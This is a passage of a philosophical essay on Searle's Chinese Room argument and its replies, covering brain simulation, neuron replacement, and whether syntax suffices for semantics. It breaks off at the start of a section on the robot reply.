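Searle found this an odd reply from a believer in strong AI. He had thought the whole idea was that the mind is to the brain as a program is to the hardware, so that one could study the mind without studying neurons. This is a fair criticism of a research programme, since copying a brain would not tell anyone what makes it a mind. But it does not answer the reply, because strong AI needs only one program that is sufficient for understanding. A simulated brain would meet that requirement, even if much shorter programs would too.

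### Valves and water pipes

Searle's main answer was to have the person operate a huge set of water pipes with valves, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the person follows a program written in English to open and close the right valves, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle pointed out that neither the person nor the pipes understand Chinese, and he thought it absurd to say that the two together do.

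The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the water-pipe version of the argument no longer rests on the person's ignorance. In the original room, the person handled the questions and answers and could report not understanding them. The person operating the valves only helps carry out the causal process, and we should not expect them to follow the story any more than we expect a surgeon to know what a patient is dreaming, so the argument now depends on our feeling that plumbing cannot understand anything.

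The encyclopedia traces this feeling to Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that machines cannot perceive. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would see only chemicals passing between cells, and Searle believed that brains do understand. He therefore needs a reason to trust the feeling about pipes but not about neurons. Kurzweil argued in 2002 that one could use Searle's reasoning to deny that human brains understand, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

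To those who would say that the person and the pipes together understand Chinese, Searle replied that the person could learn the layout of the pipes and do all the firings in imagination. This repeats his answer to the systems reply and has the same gap. It would also require the person to keep track of about 10¹⁴ connections, roughly as many as their own brain has, since Churchland and Churchland put a brain at about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ connections each.

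### Crowds in place of neurons

Other writers replaced the pipes with people. In the earliest version, a 1961 story by Mickevich (writing as A. Dneprov), mathematics students in a stadium act as a digital computer, not a brain. But the protagonist anticipates Searle's later view of the brain when he calls thinking "a higher form of motion of living matter".

Philosophers took up the idea in the 1970s as an objection to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Davis described a giant robot in a 1974 talk, in which telephone lines and offices full of people did the work of the nerves involved in pain. If functionalism is true, the robot would be in real pain when the staff carried out the right procedures, whatever the staff themselves felt.

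In 1978 Block imagined the whole population of China doing the work of one brain. Each citizen has a list of telephone numbers. At a set time some of them call the people on their lists, who then call the people on theirs. Nobody has to say anything, because only the pattern of calls matters, and it matches the pattern of neurons firing in the brain of someone in pain, for example. Block thought it implausible that China could be in pain when no citizen felt any. One could also ask whether China could understand a story when no citizen understood it.

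The person in Searle's room works through a description of a process, whereas the citizens of Block's nation cause one another to act in the same pattern as a brain's neurons do, with no one outside the pattern carrying it out. The nation is therefore closer to a second brain made of unusual parts than to a simulation of one. The objection that a simulated brain would lack understanding because it is only a description of a brain does not apply to the nation.

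Searle himself imagined a gymnasium full of people simulating a neural network. Churchland and Churchland thought it irrelevant that none of these people understands Chinese, since no neuron understands English either. Copeland thought the gymnasium argument contains the same part-to-whole fallacy as the Chinese Room argument. He also denied that the theory of neural networks implies that a room full of people could simulate a brain.

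Neither objection shows that the crowd would understand. Those who deny that it would rely on how strange the idea sounds, and Harnad, who agreed with Searle about programs, thought this was weak evidence. He said that Searle could not imagine how a "gymful of boys" could be thinking, but that he himself could not imagine how a lump of neurons could.

### Networks and rules

The gymnasium was Searle's answer to connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple units, loosely resembling neurons, that excite or inhibit one another. Churchland and Churchland thought that brain-like networks escaped Searle's argument even if it was sound. They described three differences between a brain and a conventional computer:

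- The brain processes signals in millions of pathways at once. The retina sends almost a million distinct signals together to the next stage of the visual system, whereas a desktop computer of the time took in 8, 16 or 32 elements at once.
- A neuron's response is not a matter of 0 or 1. Its rate of firing varies continuously with the signals it receives.
- Many bundles of nerve fibres have counterparts that run in the opposite direction, so later stages of processing can affect earlier ones. This makes the brain's behaviour partly independent of what is happening to the senses.

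In their view, such a network may learn to manipulate symbols by rules, but this is only one of many skills, not its basic way of working.

Clark held a similar view, which he called "microfunctionalism". He thought Block's doubts about functionalism would be justified if a system were described in terms of large parts, because two systems could match that description although only one of them has experiences. But he thought a finer description, at the level of neural networks, could still capture what matters.

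Accepting Searle's argument for rule-following programs while rejecting it for networks is harder than it looks. As Searle pointed out, one person can do the gymnasium's computation step by step, for instance by writing down a number for each unit's activity. That person would still be following rules for handling symbols by their shapes, even if no single number stood for a concept such as "hamburger".

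Suppose that a network of this kind would understand Chinese. If the person's simulation would also produce understanding, then a rule book can be enough, and Searle is wrong about at least one program. If only a machine with real parallel connections would understand, then the program is not enough, which is what Searle was trying to prove. Clark can choose the first option. Churchland and Churchland seem closer to the second, because they place their hopes in "a non-biological but massively parallel machine". Their quarrel with Searle would then be mainly about which physical features of the brain matter, and whether something other than a brain could have them.

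### Replacing one neuron at a time

Pylyshyn raised a more awkward problem for Searle in a 1980 commentary. Suppose surgeons replace more and more of your brain cells with integrated circuit chips that respond to every input exactly as the cells did. You would presumably go on talking just as you do now. But Pylyshyn thought that on Searle's view you would "eventually stop meaning anything by it", and your words would become noises that the circuits caused you to make.

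Cole and Foelber developed the idea in 1984, and Chalmers did so in 1996. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects it to the Chinese Room with the story of a patient called Otto, who has nothing to do with the Otto who relied on a notebook:

1. A disease disables one of Otto's neurons. Surgeons place an artificial neuron beside it, which someone can control by radio.
2. The controller is Searle, in the Chinese Room. When neighbouring neurons stimulate the artificial one, a light goes on in the room. Searle follows his program and works some valves and switches, and the artificial neuron releases the chemical that passes the signal on. Searle and Otto do not know about each other.
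3. The artificial neuron does what the natural one used to do, so the rest of Otto's nervous system behaves as before.
4. The disease spreads, and Searle takes over more and more neurons.

Otto presumably still understands his own language after he loses the first neuron. If he no longer does by the time Searle controls all of them, he must have stopped somewhere in between. It would be strange if he stopped suddenly, because of one neuron among a hundred billion. If his understanding fades gradually, there is a stage at which he only half understands what he says but still insists that he understands it perfectly, because the artificial neurons produce the same speech as the natural ones would have. The remaining possibility is that he understands throughout. In that case, Searle is running a program that sustains Otto's understanding, but he doesn't know this.

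Chalmers argued that if we can turn one system into another, gradually or by switching back and forth between flesh and silicon, it is implausible that only one of them has a basic mental property such as conscious experience. Because this argument rests on plausibility, it shows that Searle's view has odd consequences but not that it is inconsistent.

In his 1980 paper, Searle left open whether something with a different chemistry could have the brain's causal powers. He could therefore respond that if the chips have those powers, Otto goes on understanding because of what the chips physically do. If they only match the neurons' inputs and outputs, Otto may stop understanding.

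In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined a patient whose doctors replace his failing brain with silicon chips, and described several possible outcomes. The patient's mental life might continue as before. He might remain fully conscious but become paralysed. Or his experience might shrink while his behaviour stayed the same, so that he wanted to cry out that he was going blind but heard his own voice saying he could see a red object. Searle thought logic alone could not rule out any of these outcomes.

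The last outcome answers the question of whether the patient would notice, but it fits badly with Searle's other views. Suppose half of the patient's neurons remain. They receive the same signals as before, so they fire exactly as they would have if nothing had changed. If brain processes cause thoughts, as Searle believed, it is unclear what could cause the patient's new and desperate thought that he is going blind. The chips might cause it, but then Searle would have to say that chips can produce thoughts.

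Block has given Searle's side a better answer. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, reports his objection that the thought experiment begs the question. If consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, then the patient's experience does change as the chips go in. But the patient need not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. This answer is consistent, but it implies that people could be badly mistaken about whether they understand what they are saying. That makes it harder for Searle to rely on his own sense that he understands English and not Chinese.

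Others doubt that the replacement is possible. According to Seth, Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that replacing living parts with non-living ones would inevitably change how the brain works and how the person behaves. Rosa Cao points to nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain and passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Chintaluri and Vogels found that some neurons' firing may protect them from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so even the electrical activity that the chip is supposed to copy may help keep the cell alive. If no chip can match a neuron in every situation, the patient's behaviour would change, and we would have no reason to insist that his mind stays the same.

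These objections are serious for anyone who uses the case to predict what real silicon would do. Seth adds that it is hard to learn about our world from situations that we have good reason to think the laws of nature rule out. But someone defending Searle has to be careful with this reply, because nobody could really run a fluent program by hand either. Searle's argument ignores a person's short life and limited memory, so his critics can ask for similar leeway about nitric oxide.

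Even if chips could replace neurons without any loss, that would not show that a program is enough for understanding, because the chips would be physical devices that affect one another directly, as neurons do. The version with Otto is a stronger challenge to Searle because the person in the room does the work of every neuron by following a program. Still, Otto has eyes, ears and a past, so his case does not show that the program would be enough for a system without them.

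### Simulated rainstorms and simulated sums

Searle thought the brain simulator failed because it copied what he called the "formal shadow" of the neuron firings and left out their power to produce intentional states. More generally, he accused proponents of strong AI of confusing simulation with duplication. He pointed out that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone drenched, and asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

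Searle's examples of fire and rain are a good reply to someone who thinks that an accurate model of a process must have all the properties of that process. But some simulations do produce what they simulate. Someone discussing the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* pointed out that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. So the comparison with rain helps Searle only if understanding is more like being wet than like adding. The calculator does not refute Searle, since adding is not understanding, but it shows that fire and rain alone cannot settle the matter.

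Seth argues that a simulation is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Computation is sufficient if the thing is itself a computation, but not for digestion, which requires food. He also rejects the reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person inside it, because the reply assumes that computation is sufficient for experience.

Seth thinks accurate simulations of some kinds of intelligence may count as real intelligence, because intelligence is broadly about what a system can do. For example, a computer does play a version of chess. He does not think the same follows for consciousness. Understanding a story is hard to classify this way, because a good enough simulation may have it if it consists in drawing the right inferences and answering questions, but may not if it has to involve experience, as Searle later held.

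### Which powers of the brain?

Searle claimed that intentionality is a biological phenomenon that depends on the brain's causal powers, much as photosynthesis and lactation depend on particular chemical processes. A simulation of lactation produces no milk, however accurate it is. This would explain how the pipes could share the brain's pattern of activity and still understand nothing. When critics suggested that engineers might one day build devices with the relevant causal powers, he said he had no real objection, except that this redefined "artificial intelligence" as anything artificial that produces and explains cognition.

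Searle did not say what the powers are, and his comparison with photosynthesis shows why this is a problem. A chemist can check whether a new process makes sugar without knowing how plants do it. Nobody has a similar test for whether a new device produces intentionality, and Searle did not accept good conversation as one. He called the question of whether Martians have minds empirical, but did not say what observation would answer it.

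His critics proposed that the brain's causal powers might lie in the formal pattern he had dismissed. Boden wrote in 1988 that the information-bearing functions of the brain's chemistry matter for psychology, not the chemistry as such. Pinker located the powers in patterns of connection that carry out the right information processing. Neither proved this, but Searle had not shown that they were wrong. He concluded that the pattern is not enough because the pipes have it and, to him, obviously understand nothing, so his argument still depends on an intuition about plumbing.

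Seth has tried to say more about why biology might matter, though for consciousness rather than understanding. In Searle's version of biological naturalism, conscious states are higher-level features of brain processes. Seth uses the term for the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not think life has to be based on carbon. He presents his arguments as reasons to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, not as a disproof.

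Seth starts from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. We perceive the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals. Some of the predictions concern the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels, which would explain why they are experienced as good or bad. Each neuron also has to maintain itself. Living cells continually rebuild their own material and the boundary between themselves and their surroundings, a property that biologists call autopoiesis. A computer does not do this. Seth argues that one cannot separate what a cell does from what it is in the way that one can separate a program from the machine that runs it.

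This is more informative than "causal powers equal to those of the brain", because it names processes that scientists can look for. It also leaves more room for disagreement. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. The objection seems strongest against prediction, since a computer can also predict its inputs and correct its errors. Self-production is much harder to find outside living things. It is easy to see why a cell that has to rebuild itself might be able to feel hungry, but less clear why self-production should be needed for knowing that the man in the story did not eat his hamburger.

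## Is syntax never enough for meaning?

Searle thought he could refute strong AI without knowing what gives the brain its powers. In 1984 he presented an argument that mentions neither neurons nor a room. In the wording of Searle's 1990 article, it has three axioms and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
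4. So programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

If syntax were constitutive of semantics, having a meaning would just be having a certain form. If syntax were sufficient for semantics, anything with the right form would have to have a meaning, even if meaning were something more than form.

Melnyk (1996), in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, worked out how the conclusion follows. Suppose running some program were enough to make a machine think about Vienna. A thought about Vienna has content, so running the program would be enough to give content to some state of the machine. But if programs are purely syntactic, running one only relates the machine's states to one another by rules. Relating states by rules would therefore be enough for content, which axiom 3 rules out.

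The argument is valid if axiom 1 means that programs have *only* syntax. If it meant merely that programs have syntax, it would also be true of English sentences, which have meaning, so the conclusion would not follow. Axiom 1 looks like a truism about computers, and few people besides Dennett dispute axiom 2, so whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on axiom 3. Melnyk considers the argument Searle's best against strong AI, and suspects that Searle may have intended the Chinese Room only as a vivid way of presenting it.

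### Does the room support axiom 3?

Searle was not consistent about why axiom 3 is true. In the 1990 article he wrote that the Chinese Room had "demonstrated" it, but a few lines later he wrote that at one level it is true by definition. According to Melnyk, Searle had called it a conceptual truth in 1984 and offered no argument for it. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) quotes another of Searle's descriptions, in which the story of the room simply reminds us of a "rather obvious point".

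Suppose first that the room is evidence for axiom 3. The argument is then that the person has all the syntax anyone could supply but does not know what the symbols mean, so syntax is not enough for meaning. This shows at most that running the program does not give *the person* the meanings. Axiom 3 also applies to the whole system, so Searle must answer the systems reply before he can infer the axiom from the room. In 1990 he claimed that the reply fails on purely logical grounds, because shuffling symbols gives no access to their meanings, whether the person or the whole room does it. But that is just axiom 3 applied to the room, and Searle cannot use axiom 3 to dismiss the main objection to the room if the room is also his evidence for the axiom.

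If axiom 3 is instead true by definition, it needs no support from the room, but it is doubtful that definitions can establish so much. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), an address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle called it a "simple logical truth" that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it. These are separate claims, because syntax and semantics could differ in definition while the right syntax still guaranteed a semantics. Having three equal sides, for example, is a different property from having three equal angles, yet any triangle on a flat surface that has one also has the other. Rapaport replied to Searle that his supposed logical truths can be denied without inconsistency.

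Searle did try to find an inconsistency. He imagined that some undetectable Chinese thinking is going on in the room. The person gets bored and interprets the symbols as chess moves, while someone looking through the window interprets them as predictions about the stock market. Searle asked which meaning the system was giving off, and concluded that the symbols have none of their own. The question is fair, but it does not expose a contradiction. Someone who believes in the hidden thinking needs to say what makes it *Chinese* thinking, and might have an answer. It is also far from clear that the chess interpretation would work, because a conversation about hamburgers would probably come out as a string of illegal moves unless the person kept changing the code.

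The definition of the word "meaning" may also not settle the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wakefield argued in 2003, following Block, that a computational account of meaning is a scientific theory rather than an analysis of our ordinary concept, so it must be judged by what it explains and may require us to revise our intuitions. People who knew how to use the word "water" could not have learned from its definition that water is H₂O. If meaning is like water in this respect, axiom 3 may still be true, but it needs an argument.

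### The same sentences about different things

Melnyk offered two examples on Searle's behalf. In the first, someone teaches you all the grammar of Russian, but uses labels such as "Type A Symbol" in place of "verb" and "noun". You could then sort grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without knowing what a single word meant. You would have to take the teacher's word that this was a language and not a meaningless system invented as a joke. The example shows that knowing the syntax is not enough to know the semantics, but it does not quite show that the syntax fails to determine the semantics, since facts can determine an answer that no one is able to work out.

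His second example avoids this problem. In elementary logic, students write formulas such as "Fa", in which "a" names something and "F" stands for a property. The formula might mean that Aristotle is a philosopher or that Paris is a city. The rules for forming and deriving formulas are the same either way, so they cannot determine which it means.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had a stronger argument of this kind. It shows that reference can vary even if we hold fixed which sentences are true as well as the rules. A very small world is enough to see how it works. Suppose that the only two things in it are an angry man and a burnt hamburger, which the man has ordered. The language has two names and three predicates, and one can interpret them in two ways:

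| Expression | Intended interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Lee" | the man | the hamburger |
| "Patty" | the hamburger | the man |
| "is angry" | true of the man only | true of the hamburger only |
| "is burnt" | true of the hamburger only | true of the man only |
| "ordered" | holds from the man to the hamburger | holds from the hamburger to the man |

The sentence "Lee is angry" is true on the intended interpretation, because "Lee" refers to the man and "is angry" is true of him. It is also true on the swapped interpretation, because there "Lee" refers to the hamburger and "is angry" is true of the hamburger. "Lee ordered Patty" and "Something is burnt" are also true on both interpretations, while "Lee is burnt", "Patty ordered Lee" and "Everything is burnt" are false on both.

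This works for every sentence of the language. The swap replaces each object with exactly one other, for names and predicates alike, so a name's new referent falls under a predicate's new interpretation exactly when the old referent fell under the old one. Words such as "not", "and" and "or" depend only on whether the sentences they join are true, and "something" and "everything" still range over the same two objects. The method also works in larger worlds. If ten objects each have a name, there are 3,628,800 ways to match the names to the objects, and one can adjust the predicates to suit each.

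The two interpretations may agree only about how things actually are. If the man calmed down, "Lee is angry" should become false, and the swapped interpretation does not obviously allow for that. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes Putnam's answer. He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that it would be true in exactly the same possible situations as before. If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries. If a cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree, it refers to cats. In all other situations it refers to quarks. The reference of "mat" changes to match. Abbott and Hauser's general point is that fixing the conditions under which sentences are true does not fix what their words refer to.

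According to PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, Putnam thought it absurd that our words might really refer to cherries, and he took this result to be a consequence of metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of our minds and theories. But one can use the example without taking a side on metaphysical realism. A program that followed rules about the shapes "Lee", "Patty" and "is angry" would go through the same steps whichever interpretation was correct, so its form does not determine what its symbols refer to. This is the best reason to accept axiom 3, so long as semantics includes reference, as it does for Searle.

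David Lewis replied to Putnam in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the world helps to fix reference. Some classes mark real similarities in nature, while others are arbitrary collections, and he thought words refer to the natural classes where possible. That would exclude the cherries and quarks. It doesn't help with the man and the hamburger, because the swapped interpretation is just as natural as the intended one. "Is angry" could mean being burnt, "is burnt" could mean being angry, and "ordered" could mean having been ordered by. But such reinterpretations must be much harder to find for a vocabulary of many thousands of words. If Lewis is right, a large enough system of symbols might have only a few reasonable interpretations, and the size of the program would matter to what its symbols mean. Axiom 3 could still be true, since the world, and not the shapes alone, would rule out the other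 interpretations. Lewis allowed that some indeterminacy would remain.

The example also creates a difficulty for Searle, because one could reinterpret the states of a brain in the same way without changing how the neurons fire. So if internal relations do not fix what a program's symbols refer to, they do not fix what a person's thoughts refer to either. People's thoughts do refer to things, so something else must fix what they refer to, and axiom 3 leaves open what that is and whether a computer could have it.

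### Formal systems, program texts and running machines

So far "syntax" has meant the form of some symbols. But people in this debate apply the word to three different things, and it is easy to draw a conclusion about one from facts about another:

- An uninterpreted formal system is an abstract object, made up of symbols and rules for combining them. A logician specifies it first and supplies an interpretation later, if at all.
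- A program text is a set of instructions, such as the ledger in the room before anyone has opened it.
- A running machine is a physical thing whose states cause one another. Programmers describe its voltages as 0s and 1s, but nothing inside it reads them.

The logic students' formulas belong to a formal system, whereas strong AI is a claim about running machines. Dennett assumed that Searle understood this. But he suspected that some of Searle's readers found the conclusion obvious because they were thinking of a program on a shelf, and a program on a shelf cannot even add 2 and 2.

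Margaret Boden made a related point, which she called the English reply. *Boden's Reply*, an outline of her argument, explains that the person has to understand enough English to follow the rule book, so the room contains at least some intentionality. She also held that computer programs are not purely formal, because they are procedural, meaning that they make things happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Haugeland likewise argued that we can make sense of a processor as carrying out a program only if the program's commands are meaningful to the processor. This may be a reason to doubt that running programs have no semantics at all. But an instruction to copy a symbol from one place to another is about the symbol and the places. Even if a processor understood such instructions perfectly, it would not follow that anything understood the story about the restaurant.

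The best-known form of the objection is a parody by Chalmers. He later published it in a book, but Chalmers (1990), in *Re: No more Chinese rooms, please?*, had already posted a version to an online discussion group:

1. Recipes are completely syntactic.
2. Cakes are crumbly.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
4. So implementing the right recipe cannot be sufficient to produce a cake.

The conclusion is plainly false. A recipe is text, but a cook who follows it produces a physical object with properties that no text has. Chalmers thought the same is true of programs. Axiom 1 is about programs, but strong AI is a claim about the physical systems that run them.

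The parody does expose a flaw. A program text is purely syntactic, but it does not follow that a machine running it has only syntactic properties. Searle agrees that the machine has other properties. His own computers give off heat, and he saw no logical reason why they could not give off consciousness too. But he would attribute any such consciousness to the machine's physics, which, as he reminded the Churchlands, is irrelevant according to strong AI.

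Searle can also point to a difference between recipes and programs. A recipe specifies its ingredients, and whether a cake crumbles depends a lot on its flour and butter. A program does not specify what the machine is made of, so silicon, beer cans or a person with a pencil could run it. These have very little in common, but according to strong AI, whatever they share by virtue of running the program must be enough for a mind.

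In Melnyk's reconstruction of the argument, Searle takes a program to be a set of rules of the form "if the machine is in state S1 and receives input I1, it must go into state S2 and produce output O1." A machine runs the program if one can match its physical states one to one with these abstract states, so that it moves between them as the rules require and would still have done so with different inputs. Running the program therefore guarantees only that the machine's states stand in certain relations to *one another*. This is a better version of axiom 1, because it is about running machines, and the parody does not apply to it.

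Axiom 3 then has to become the claim that no relations among a machine's states are enough to give any of them content. The example of the man and the hamburger supports this claim too, at least for reference. Even if the relations among the states are causal, they would stay the same if one swapped what the states stood for.

Melnyk accepted that the argument is probably sound given this account of running a program, but thought Searle had no good reason to prefer this account to another one. On Melnyk's alternative, a machine runs the program only if some of its states also have the right causal connections to things outside the machine. For example, the state that counts as input I1 might have to depend on the presence of red objects. Running a program would then involve more than relations among internal states, so axiom 1 would be false.

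This proposal is coherent, and it still allows programs to run on machines made of very different materials, but it defends strong AI by changing the thesis. The account that Melnyk attributes to Searle is the usual one, as Melnyk acknowledges, and it underlies the idea that a computer on a desk could understand a story because of its software. On the alternative account, the person in a sealed room might not be running the relevant program, since nothing would connect the symbols to restaurants or hamburgers. Searle would probably say that this concedes his point in different terms.

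### Does syntax depend on an observer?

Searle had objected to strong AI on the grounds that a computer has syntax but no semantics. In the 1990s he argued that it does not have syntax either, except in relation to someone who interprets it that way. He claimed that one can assign a computational interpretation to anything, and that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called this an obvious point that he should have seen ten years earlier.

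This gives Searle a new argument. Whether something has a mind does not depend on how anyone interprets it. So if running a program does depend on interpretation, having a mind cannot consist in running a program. The argument does not need axiom 3, so doubts about that axiom do not affect it.

Searle's later claim that syntax exists only for observers fits badly with his original argument. When he applied axiom 1 to a running machine, he assumed that the machine really has syntax and objected that it has nothing more. If syntax exists only for observers, what the machine really has is a very complicated set of physical causes and effects, and axiom 3 doesn't rule out getting meaning from those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a toaster. If light bread counts as 0 and dark bread as 1, a toaster can be described as a device for rewriting 0s as 1s, but that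 description doesn't stop it from making toast.

Searle's critics denied that syntax depends on observers to this extent. Block, Chalmers and Haugeland objected that a machine runs a program only if it *would have* done something else had the input been different. A calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 3 would have shown 6 for 2 + 4. Someone might pair the successive states of a wall with the calculator's states as it worked out the first sum, but nothing about the wall makes it true that it would have given 6 for the second. Mark Bishop had argued that any open physical system can match the steps of a particular run of a program. Rapaport similarly replied that a system that does part of what a thinking machine does need not be thinking. Georges Rey added that syntactic properties may be missing from physics without being relative to observers, which also seems true of the property of being a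 kidney.

The critics are right about the wall, but Searle's claim is partly true. Consider a circuit with two inputs, whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit computes "and". If high voltage stands for 0, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same circuit computes "or". We decide which function it computes by choosing what the voltages stand for, but the circuit itself determines how its output voltage depends on its input voltages.

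Searle therefore cannot fully maintain both arguments. If running a program is a matter of interpretation, he has a quick refutation of strong AI, but he can no longer argue that a computer fails to understand because it has only syntax. If running a program is an objective matter, as his critics maintain, the refutation fails, but he can still make the original argument. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whether the objective pattern of causes in a machine could be enough for meaning, which in turn depends on what meaning is.

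### Meaning as a place in a network

According to conceptual role semantics, a symbol or mental state gets its meaning from its connections to other symbols or states in the same system, especially in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer state that represents kiwis because of its links to states for "bird" and "flightless". The state for "flightless" might get its content from a link between "not" and "able to fly", and so on through a vast network that works like a mental dictionary. If this theory is correct, axiom 3 is false, because the right relations among a machine's states would be enough for meaning.

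The theory supports the systems reply. For the person in the room, the character for "hamburger" leads only to more rules about shapes. In the whole system, the same character might be connected to those for beef, buns, hunger and restaurants in a way that allows sensible inferences about all of them. The system could then understand the word even though the person does not.

It also gives a reason not to extend the verdict on SAM to larger programs. SAM's "hamburger" was connected to ordering, eating and paying, and little else. If a word's meaning is its place in a network, SAM's word meant something like "a thing people order in restaurants", if it meant anything. A program that could answer any reasonable question about hamburgers would need a far richer network, and its word might come close to meaning what ours does. Someone who accepts this theory can agree with Searle about SAM but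 disagree about larger programs, without believing in a mysterious critical size.

Rapaport's version, which he calls syntactic semantics, tries to bring reference into the network. Searle talks as if understanding a word meant attaching it to something outside the mind. Rapaport replies that a system can use an outside thing only by sensing it, which leaves an internal state that represents it. The system can then link the word to that state. Because both are inside the system, the link is a relation among symbols and therefore syntactic.

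Rapaport applied the theory to Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. She later described realising that the letters her teacher was spelling into one hand named the water running over the other. On Rapaport's account, she connected two internal representations, one of the finger movements and one of the water. He still defended this use of the theory in *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down* (2018), a reply to the critic Cem Bozşahin.

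The main objection to both theories is that the connections in a network do not determine what it is about. One can swap the man and the hamburger without changing any connection between "Lee", "Patty" and "is angry". Adding internal representations of the two objects would not help, because these are more states in the network, and one can ask what *they* represent. In Keller's case, the natural answer is that her internal state represented water because water was running over her hand, which is a fact about her surroundings, not about relations among her internal states. Wakefield defended computational accounts of meaning against the charge that they are unintuitive, but he thought they had a serious problem of indeterminacy.

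Rapaport could say that people are in the same position as the computer, since nobody can compare their ideas with the world from outside their own mind. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the person, unlike the computer, has direct access to hamburgers. But it does not show that internal links are enough for meaning, because a person's thoughts may refer to hamburgers because of facts that the person cannot check.

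Defenders of conceptual role semantics have two other replies. The first is that a place in the network accounts for one part of meaning, such as what follows from a sentence, and that reference needs something more. Block proposed a combination of this kind in 1986. It is plausible, but a program would then supply only part of what understanding requires. The second reply is that understanding does not require definite reference. The whole system might then understand "hamburger" in the sense of knowing how the word relates to every other word, though that kind of understanding would hardly satisfy Searle.

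Another worry is that the network keeps changing. If every connection contributes to the meaning of "hamburger", then people who learn that some hamburgers contain beans have changed what they mean by the word, and probably no two people mean quite the same thing by it. A defender has to say which connections matter, and it is not obvious how to choose them.

### Meaning as a form of consciousness

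On a very different view, the basic kind of intentionality belongs to conscious experience. Having a certain kind of experience is already thinking of or perceiving something, and other things have meaning only through their relation to experiences. Philosophers call this phenomenal intentionality, and Terry Horgan is one of its leading defenders. Searle's later position is close to it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identified intrinsic intentionality with conscious intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a slightly weaker claim to him, that a state with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious.

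If this is right, the whole system understands Chinese only if it is conscious, or could be, and a perfect network of inferences would not be enough. This explains why Searle gave so much weight to how things seem to the person in the room.

But it also changes axiom 3, which becomes the claim that syntax is not enough for *consciousness*. That may be true, but it is hardly true by definition. The example of the man and the hamburger does not support it either, because it is about what symbols refer to, not whether anyone has experiences. Chalmers observed in 1996 that the real issue in Searle's later writings is consciousness. In a 1990 post, Chalmers had called himself a "dyed-in-the-wool" supporter of strong AI. Someone who believes the right program would produce consciousness could accept that meaning depends on consciousness and still think the whole system understands.

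The main objection is that much meaning seems to have nothing to do with experience. Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France and understands English. Searle can reply that these states could become conscious when the person wakes. But then the sleeper's belief is about Paris because of what it would lead to in other circumstances, and conceptual role semantics explains meaning by the same kind of fact. Searle would have to explain why only effects on consciousness count.

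Dennett thought Searle had confused the claim that one cannot derive semantics from syntax with the claim that one cannot derive *consciousness* of semantics from syntax. He thought Searle never considered that a system might have semantics without being conscious of it. Dennett also denied that anything has intrinsic intentionality. On his account, we attribute beliefs to people, animals and machines because this helps us predict what they will do. On this view, a machine running the right program would have all the intentionality there is, and the whole system, if it worked quickly enough, could understand Chinese in the same sense as anyone else.

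Dennett's position has its own problem, because attributing a belief to something is itself a thought, and it is hard to see how all thoughts could get their content from being useful to some other thinker. Searle had made much the same point when he wrote that attributions of meaning always depend on the intrinsic intentionality of the people who make them. Dennett can answer that predictions work or fail whether or not anyone makes them, but he still has to explain why a prediction is about one thing and not another.

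Consciousness may not solve that problem either. Putnam (1981), in *Reason, truth and history*, remarked that a line does not represent Winston Churchill just because it looks like him. The same seems true of mental images, however vivid. When people today think about Aristotle, they are thinking about one particular man, but nothing in how those thoughts feel distinguishes him from some other bearded Greek who taught philosophy.

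## Would connections to the world supply reference?

If neither the form of a thought nor the way it feels settles which bearded Greek it is about, then something outside the thinker probably does, namely some connection between the thought and Aristotle himself. Such connections might also supply what the Chinese Room lacks. According to the robot reply, which Searle had heard at Yale, a computer could understand language if engineers gave it a body, with cameras and microphones to sense its surroundings and wheels and arms to act on them. It could then learn what a hamburger is much as a child does, by seeing one, handling it and hearing people name it.

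### More digits for the person

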